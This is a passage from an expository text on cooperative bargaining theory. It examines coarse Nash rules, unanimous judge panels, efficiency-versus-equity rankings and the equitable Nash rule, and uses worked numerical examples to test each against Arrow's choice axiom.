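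2. *Nothing beats a selected vector.* If the rule selects x from S, the contraction half makes it select x from H(x, y) for every y in S.
3. *The rule selects every unbeaten vector.* If nothing in S beats x, the rule selects x from H(x, y) for every y in S. By weak expansion, it also selects x from the union of any finite number of these hulls. Such unions can come as close to S as we like, so by continuity the rule selects x from S.

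Ties under the rule need not be transitive, as they would be if it satisfied Arrow's axiom. It may select both x and y from their hull, and both y and z from theirs, although x beats z.

### Coarse Nash rules

If the rule is also scale invariant, only proportional changes in utility matter, as they did for complete orderings. Let J be the set of changes in log-utilities that count as improvements. Then y beats x when

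(log y₁ − log x₁, …, log yₙ − log xₙ) is in J.

Nakada and Nakamura call J an *improving set* if it has three properties:

- It is open, so a small enough adjustment to an improvement still leaves an improvement.
- It contains every change that raises everybody's utility, and no change that raises nobody's.
- The sum of any two changes in J is also in J.

A *coarse Nash rule* selects the vectors from which no change in J is feasible. Nakada and Nakamura prove that the coarse Nash rules are exactly the rules that satisfy scale invariance and the conditions in their previous theorem.

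With a complete ordering, half of an improvement, measured in logarithms, is also an improvement. This need not be true when the ordering is incomplete, because the arbitrator may be unable to judge whether half the change is better or worse. The set of improvements can therefore have many shapes and need not be convex.

Each of the largest improving sets consists of all changes with w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ > 0 for some list of weights, and gives a weighted Nash rule. The smallest improving set contains only the changes that raise everybody's utility. It gives the rule that selects every weakly efficient vector, which from A means the entire staircase.

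For an intermediate case, suppose y beats x when y's product of utilities is more than 1.2 times x's, or when y gives everybody more. The table applies this rule to the three corners of A, then adds (5, 8).

| Vector | Product | Among the corners of A | After adding (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 32 | selected | beaten by (5, 8) |
| (6, 6) | 36 | selected | selected |
| (12, 1) | 12 | beaten by both others | beaten by all others |
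| (5, 8) | 40 | not feasible | selected |

At first, (6, 6) does not beat (4, 8), because its product, 36, is only 1.125 times the other's, 32. Once (5, 8) is added, (4, 8) drops out and (6, 6) stays, because the product of (5, 8) is 1.25 times that of (4, 8) but only about 1.11 times that of (6, 6). The expansion half forbids this pattern. Ties are also not transitive here, since (6, 6) ties with both (4, 8) and (5, 8), but (5, 8) beats (4, 8). From A as a whole, the rule also selects the parts of the staircase next to (4, 8) and (6, 6) where the product is at least 30.

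The improving set here contains every change whose entries sum to more than log 1.2, about 0.18, and every change that raises everybody's utility. Nakada and Nakamura give the same kind of example but write the threshold as a difference between products. Their own definition implies a ratio, because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A difference between products would also violate scale invariance. With a threshold of 5, (6, 6) would not beat (4, 8), because the products differ by 4. If we tripled person 1's utilities, the products would differ by 12, and the first option would beat the second.

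A threshold like this resembles *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. But Tyson models satisficing as a failure to notice differences between options in larger menus. In his example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The decision-maker accepts the best three when all four are available, but only the best one when the worst is removed. This violates the contraction half, which a coarse Nash rule always satisfies.

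### A panel that must be unanimous

Another kind of improving set represents a panel of judges who use different weights. One vector beats another only if its weighted product is larger for every judge. Suppose one judge gives person 1 a weight of 1/3 and another gives 2/3. Both score (6, 6) at 6, but they score (4, 8) at about 6.35 and 5.04, so they disagree about which of the two vectors is better. Both put (12, 1) below (6, 6), with scores of about 2.29 and 5.24. If (5, 8) becomes available, it scores about 6.84 and 5.85, so it beats (4, 8) but not (6, 6). This panel therefore makes the same selections from these vectors as the 1.2 threshold.

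The rule has to require unanimity. If the support of one judge were enough, (4, 8) and (6, 6) would beat each other. For every other vector in B, one of these two gives each person at least as much, so something would beat it too, and the rule would select nothing.

A panel can also select a vector that none of its members ranks first. Suppose the judges' weights for person 1 cover the whole range from 1/4 to 3/4, and consider the hull of (1, 16), (3, 3) and (16, 1). Every judge gives (3, 3) a score of 3 and at least one of the other two vectors a score of 4 or more. But a judge with a weight of 3/4 on person 1 gives (1, 16) a score of 2, and a judge with a weight of 1/4 gives (16, 1) the same score. Neither vector beats (3, 3) unanimously, so the rule selects (3, 3).

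### Why the Nash outcome always survives

Nakada and Nakamura show that every improving set lies inside one of the largest ones. A two-person example explains why. Suppose an arbitrator counts two changes as improvements. The first doubles person 1's utility and cuts person 2's to a third, and the second halves person 1's utility and doubles person 2's. Together they leave person 1's utility unchanged and reduce person 2's to two thirds of its original level. Combining two improvements must give an improvement, but this change raises nobody's utility, so the arbitrator's views are inconsistent.

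More generally, no mixture of improvements can leave nobody better off. If one did, there would be such a mixture with rational proportions, and multiplying by a common denominator would give a sum of whole improvements that also left nobody better off. The smallest convex set containing J therefore lies on one side of a flat surface through zero, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives weights w. Every change in J raises the sum weighted by w. If x already has the largest weighted sum in S, no feasible change from x can be in J, so the coarse rule selects x.

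Each coarse Nash rule therefore selects everything that some weighted Nash rule selects, and possibly more. This result is weaker if one of the weights is zero, because the weighted rule may then select nothing. Nakada and Nakamura consider only vectors that give everyone a positive amount. If all the weight is on person 1, no such vector is best in the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, because person 1 can always take a little more.

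If the rule is anonymous, the weights can be equal. An impartial, scale-invariant arbitrator who satisfies these conditions may therefore allow settlements that the Nash rule excludes, but never rejects one that it selects.

### Applying two criteria in order

If one criterion leaves a long shortlist, a second can narrow it. Applying the two in order satisfies Arrow's axiom if both are fixed orderings, such as the product of utilities and then the smallest utility, because together they form another ordering. The procedure can violate the axiom if the first criterion is incomplete or the second changes with the feasible set.

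Tadenuma (2002), in *Efficiency first or equity first?*, studies rankings that place one allocation above another if it is Pareto-superior, and compare the two by equity only if neither is. Such a ranking may contain a cycle. We can construct one with two people's utilities by treating a smaller gap between them as more equitable. Then (4, 8) ranks above (3, 3) because both people have more. The vector (3, 3) ranks above (5, 2) because its gap is smaller, and (5, 2) ranks above (4, 8) for the same reason.

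An arbitrator who first removes inefficient vectors and then minimises the gap between the two utilities selects (5, 2) from the hull of (5, 2), (4, 8) and (3, 3). If (4, 8) is removed, (3, 3) becomes efficient and the arbitrator selects it instead, which violates the contraction half of Arrow's axiom. In *Choice-Consistent Resolutions of the Efficiency-Equity Trade-Off*, Tadenuma formulates an *equity-first* principle, which first selects the equitable allocations, if there are any. On comprehensive sets, selecting the vectors with equal utilities and then the highest of these gives the egalitarian rule, which satisfies Arrow's axiom.

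### The equitable Nash rule

The equitable Nash rule maximises the product of utilities and breaks ties by maximising the smallest normalised utility. The first criterion is complete, but the second changes with the feasible set. Xu and Yoshihara introduce the rule in *An equitable Nash solution to nonconvex bargaining problems* (2018) because the settlements selected by the Nash rule can include very unequal ones. From the comprehensive hull of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), whose products are all 36, the equitable Nash rule selects only (6, 6). The table shows how the normalised utilities change if we remove (9, 4).

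| Vector | With (9, 4) | Without (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 12) | (1/3, 1) | (1/2, 1) |
| (6, 6) | (2/3, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) |
| (9, 4) | (1, 1/3) | not feasible |

Removing (9, 4) lowers person 1's maximum from 9 to 6. Person 1's 3 units in (3, 12) are now half of that maximum instead of a third, so (3, 12) ties with (6, 6) and the rule selects both. Person 2 might now get 12 because person 1 lost an option that the rule would not have selected.

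This violates only the expansion half, but the rule can also violate the contraction half. From the hull of (3, 12), (4, 9), (6, 6) and (24, 1), it selects (6, 6), where the normalised utilities are 1/4 and 1/2. If we remove (24, 1), person 1's maximum falls from 24 to 6 and the rule selects only (4, 9), with normalised utilities of 2/3 and 3/4. The vector (24, 1) was not on the shortlist, because its product is 24.

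Xu and Yoshihara point out that the second criterion varies with the feasible set, and argue that the equitable Nash rule therefore differs from the *sequentially rationalisable* rules that Manzini and Mariotti studied, which apply two fixed relations in order. To prove that no two fixed relations can produce the equitable Nash rule, suppose a sequentially rationalisable rule selects x from both S and T. Nothing in either set eliminates x in the first round. Any vector that survives the first round in S ∪ T also survives it in whichever of S and T contains it, so it cannot eliminate x in the second round. The rule therefore selects x from S ∪ T, as weak expansion requires. The equitable Nash rule violates weak expansion, because it selects (3, 12) from its hull with (6, 6) and from its hull with (9, 4), but not from the union of the two hulls.

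For two people, the rule still respects pairwise comparisons in one way. If it selects only x from H(x, z), so that x beats z, it never selects z when x is available. Xu and Yoshihara describe the rule as rationalisable by a relation without cycles, but this is true in one direction only. Every selected vector is unbeaten, but the rule can also reject unbeaten vectors, such as (3, 12).

With three people, even this link fails to hold. The vectors (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) have the same product. In their hull, the individual maxima are 2, 2 and 8, so the vectors' smallest normalised utilities are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. The rule therefore selects only (1, 1, 8), a strange choice for a rule meant to favour equality. If we add (1, 8, 1) and (8, 1, 1), all the maxima become 8 and the rule selects only (2, 2, 2). Xu and Yoshihara's axioms for the rule include the condition that z is never selected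 when x is available, so their characterisation cannot hold for three people.

### Which maxima should count?

Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Proportional Nash solutions*, defend a changing criterion by arguing that fairness depends on which outcomes people could have had. They put the product first because any efficient, anonymous and scale-invariant rule that is minimally consistent has to select from the Nash rule's shortlist. Peitler allows the ordering to differ between feasible sets, but every rule follows some ordering within each set, so this defends the equitable Nash rule only if the rule meets further conditions. It fails Peitler's condition on lotteries in A, where it selects (6, 6), as the Nash rule does.

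The 2011 paper also proposes a version that takes the maxima from the shortlist instead of the whole feasible set. The two versions differ on the hull of (4, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (3/2, 8/3), where the last three points each have a product of 4. The original rule uses maxima of 4 and 4, and selects (2, 2). Person 1 can get at most 2 on the shortlist, so the second version uses maxima of 2 and 4, and selects (3/2, 8/3).

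In Xu and Yoshihara's interpretation of the second version, people learn that the settlement must come from the shortlist and adjust their expectations. Its advantage is that an offer like (4, 0), which gives person 2 nothing, cannot affect the result. But it violates Arrow's axiom when (9, 4) is removed from the earlier example, because that vector is on the shortlist. Unlike the original rule, it also violates the form of the axiom restricted to sets with the same individual maxima.

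### The price of breaking ties fairly

The Nash rule is the only anonymous, strongly efficient and scale-invariant rule that satisfies Arrow's axiom, and it keeps every tie. An arbitrator who wants to discard some tied settlements must therefore give up one of these four conditions, whatever second criterion they use. For example, ranking tied vectors by their smallest utility *before* normalisation preserves Arrow's axiom but not scale invariance.

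The equitable Nash rule also violates continuity. When Xu and Yoshihara lower (6, 6) slightly in the three-vector example, say to (5.99, 5.99), that vector drops off the shortlist and the rule selects (3, 12) and (9, 4) instead. Equity affects the choice only when products are exactly equal, so it never matters on convex sets, where the Nash rule selects a single vector.

An arbitrator could give equity more influence by making the shortlist with a coarse Nash rule. With the 1.2 threshold, (5.99, 5.99) would stay on the list and the second criterion would rank it above the extremes. But this would only move the jump to a lower balanced vector. If that vector fell from (5.5, 5.5) to (5.4, 5.4), its product would fall from 30.25 to 29.16, below the cut-off of 30, and the arbitrator would again switch to the extremes.

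Conley and Wilkie's 1996 rule, which Xu and Yoshihara describe in their survey, avoids both ties and jumps. It takes the Nash rule's selections, finds what the Nash outcome would be if lotteries over them were allowed, and moves from there towards the origin until it reaches a feasible vector. For the hull of (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1), the Nash outcome with lotteries is (18.5, 18.5), so the rule selects (2, 2). This treats the two people equally, but (2, 18) would give person 2 nine times as much without giving person 1 any less. The rule also violates Nash's condition. If we remove (36, 1), the lottery outcome becomes (1.5, 27) and the rule selects (1, 18), although (2, 2) is still feasible.
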